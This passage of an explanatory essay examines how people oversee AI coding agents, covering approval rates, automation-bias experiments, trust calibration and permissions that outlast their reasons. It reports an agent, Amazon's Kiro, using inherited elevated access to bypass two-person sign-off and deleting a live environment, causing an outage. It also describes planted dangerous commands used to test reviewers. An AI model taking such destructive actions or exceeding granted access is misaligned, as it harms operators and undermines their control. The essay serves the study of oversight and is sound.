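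The longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. Anthropic argues that they would have jumped with each release if autonomy depended only on what the model could do. They also didn't get shorter after each release, as we would expect if users had returned to baseline trust until they had checked the new version. This suggests that users carried their trust over from one version to the next.

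It doesn't prove this, for several reasons. We can learn little about ordinary users from one turn in a thousand. People adopt new versions at different times, and Anthropic averaged the data over seven days, so the average could hide a brief period of caution. The length of a turn also doesn't show how closely anyone was watching. A user could let a new version run for 45 minutes and read every line of its output.

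The mix of users and tasks also affects the curve. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, which Anthropic tentatively attributes to a doubling of the user base and to people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. A better test would compare the same users' approval settings just before and after an update, but Anthropic published those settings by users' experience, not by model version.

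### What an approval rate can't show

Anthropic has published two approval rates for Claude Code's permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of manual prompts, but doesn't give the sample or period. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. Both rates cover only prompts shown to users, so they exclude actions that users had already allowed to run without a prompt. The difference may reflect different users or periods, and isn't enough to show that people became less careful.

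Either rate could come from a reliable agent or an inattentive reviewer. If a share q of requests are bad, and the reviewer rejects a share d of the bad ones and none of the good ones, then

approval rate = 1 − qd

Two very different pairs of agent and reviewer can produce the same 97%:

| | Good agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 3% | 20% |
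| Share of bad requests rejected | 100% | 15% |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Errors among approved requests | 0% | 17.5% |

Out of 300 refund claims, the second pair would wrongly pay about 51. A shop that counted approvals as successes would give both agents the same track record.

The shop could test the reviewer by planting 50 refunds in the queue that it knows are wrong, with payment blocked for those claims. The careful employee would reject all 50 and the inattentive one seven or eight. To measure the errors that got through, the shop could have a second employee recheck 50 of each pair's approved claims without seeing the first decision. She should find no errors in the first pair's claims and about nine in the second's. Planted errors test only the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant, while a recheck can find any kind but will often miss rare ones.

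Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew was a coding study, but didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

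Anthropic published this study to support a product change, and the testers weren't working on their own code. Developers with something to lose may read more carefully. But the decline within sessions is worrying for a shop that has one employee review 300 refunds, because her last hundred approvals may be much weaker evidence than her first hundred.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage more when they have a real choice to consider. It doesn't prove that they catch errors better, because a user may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. The shop might get more from its employee by showing her ten unusual claims with the evidence for each than by asking her to approve 300.

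### Errors that nobody points out

Automation bias, or over-reliance on automated output, also appears in controlled experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting them took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. If rejecting a refund means filling in a form while approving it takes one click, the shop should expect the same problem.

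*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people oversee a coding agent. Each of 36 participants used the agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, one of the agent's solutions was correct, one failed the supplied checks with a comment explaining the problem, and one had a silent defect that the checks didn't detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

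Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8%). After they saw how their first three solutions had performed, they fixed it in 18 of 35 (51.4%). Feedback may have helped, though practice could explain some of the improvement.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Finding and fixing a defect takes time, though, so the extra minutes may be a result of success as well as a cause.

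Advanced Python programmers also resolved more silent defects than beginners (57.1% compared with 16.7%), but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An employee who has used the refund agent for a year may therefore review its work no better than a new colleague who knows the returns policy equally well.

Other studies suggest that automation bias is weaker among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic tasks in their own field found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. The shop can't infer its own employee's error rate from an experiment with strangers,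 which is another reason to plant errors in her queue.

### How trust responds to mistakes

People can adjust their trust to an AI system's accuracy if someone tells them when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the student.

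On the fifth question, students adopted the adviser's answer in 95% of cases if it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80% if it had been right on half of them, and 61% if it had been wrong on all four. They had learned something from its record, but most still followed it after four wrong answers in a row. Students had been unsure of their own answer to the fifth question, which made them easier to persuade.

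The four experiments mainly compared people who received feedback with people who didn't. With feedback, people followed the accurate adviser 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without it, they followed the accurate adviser 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, so they no longer trusted the adviser more when it was accurate. Jones and colleagues had told the adviser to be persuasive, and it only gave advice, so an agent doing routine work might affect people differently. But an employee who approves refunds is in much the same position as the people without feedback. She rarely finds out which refunds were wrong, so she may learn little about the agent's reliability even after working with it for a long time.

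An adviser's stated confidence could in principle make up for missing feedback. Jones and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on human advisers whose confidence matched their accuracy. Stated confidence would be less useful from an agent that reports 99% on almost every claim.

Even a visible error may change people's behaviour only briefly. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed visibly. When a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect, they resolved 1 of 11 (9.1%). The second group had only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. The difference remained after adjusting for difficulty, but its size is very uncertain. If the effect is real, one good result can undo much of the caution that a failure produced, whereas by the shop's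 calculation it takes 39 correct refunds to offset one failure.

Experiments with robots suggest that people can also react strongly to a few errors, and that trust can recover for reasons other than better performance. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people became less willing to give a robot further tasks after as few as two errors. That reaction may be sensible or excessive, depending on how many tasks went well between the errors. *When Robots Say No* (2025) compared two groups of 19 people after a robot had broken their trust. By the end, average trust was 7.89 in the group that received an explanation and 6.21 in the group that didn't. A good explanation can help the shop find the cause of an error, but the shop still needs new tests to check whether performance has improved.

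People may also need to have seen a type of failure before they can watch for it. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced agent users, and those who had encountered a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible did. Hindsight could explain some of this difference, but showing new reviewers real examples of wrong refunds and false reports is still an easy precaution.

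### Permissions that outlast their reasons

People also fail to adjust autonomy because they leave old permissions in force without reviewing them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* sorts 695 publicly documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure. One kind, which the paper calls overextension of delegated authority, covers permissions given for one purpose that later applied to something else. It accounts for 44 incidents, and in 28 of them the agent led the task.

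In December 2025, an engineer at AWS assigned Amazon's coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. The agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must sign off on changes to live systems. It deleted the environment to recreate it, which took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon had granted that access based on the engineer's role, and nobody had decided that an agent should have it. Amazon tightened its review requirements only after this outage, which was at least the second such disruption within months.

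Access can also continue after the facts that justified it have changed. Microsoft Copilot kept returning cached content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. The original access was legitimate because the repositories were public at the time.

Supervision can lapse in a similar way, without anyone changing a permission. A Tesla driver had used the car's Autopilot for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, despite repeated warnings. The car then drove under a lorry crossing the road. His good experience was evidence about how Autopilot handled the roads he had driven, but it also led him to stop watching.

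These incidents show how such failures happen but not how often, because the repositories include only what journalists and others chose to report, not failures that companies caught internally or never noticed. All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both low and high autonomy, so lowering an agent's autonomy doesn't eliminate them. A refund agent that can only make recommendations may still cause a wrong payment if the employee approves whatever it recommends.

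Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Some rules allow any command run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. The rules specify kinds of commands but not a model version, so a user who wrote a rule for one model has probably given the next model the same freedom.

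Product defaults can also change autonomy. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Auto mode replaces most approval requests with an automated check. Users who had set a different default kept it, but for many others, the agent could now take most actions without their approval, regardless of their own experience with it. Anthropic's tests may justify the change on average, but they don't measure how well the agent handles any one user's work.

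Expiry dates like those in Zeltser's matrix would make someone reconsider such permissions. The refund shop could also have them expire whenever the model or its tools change.
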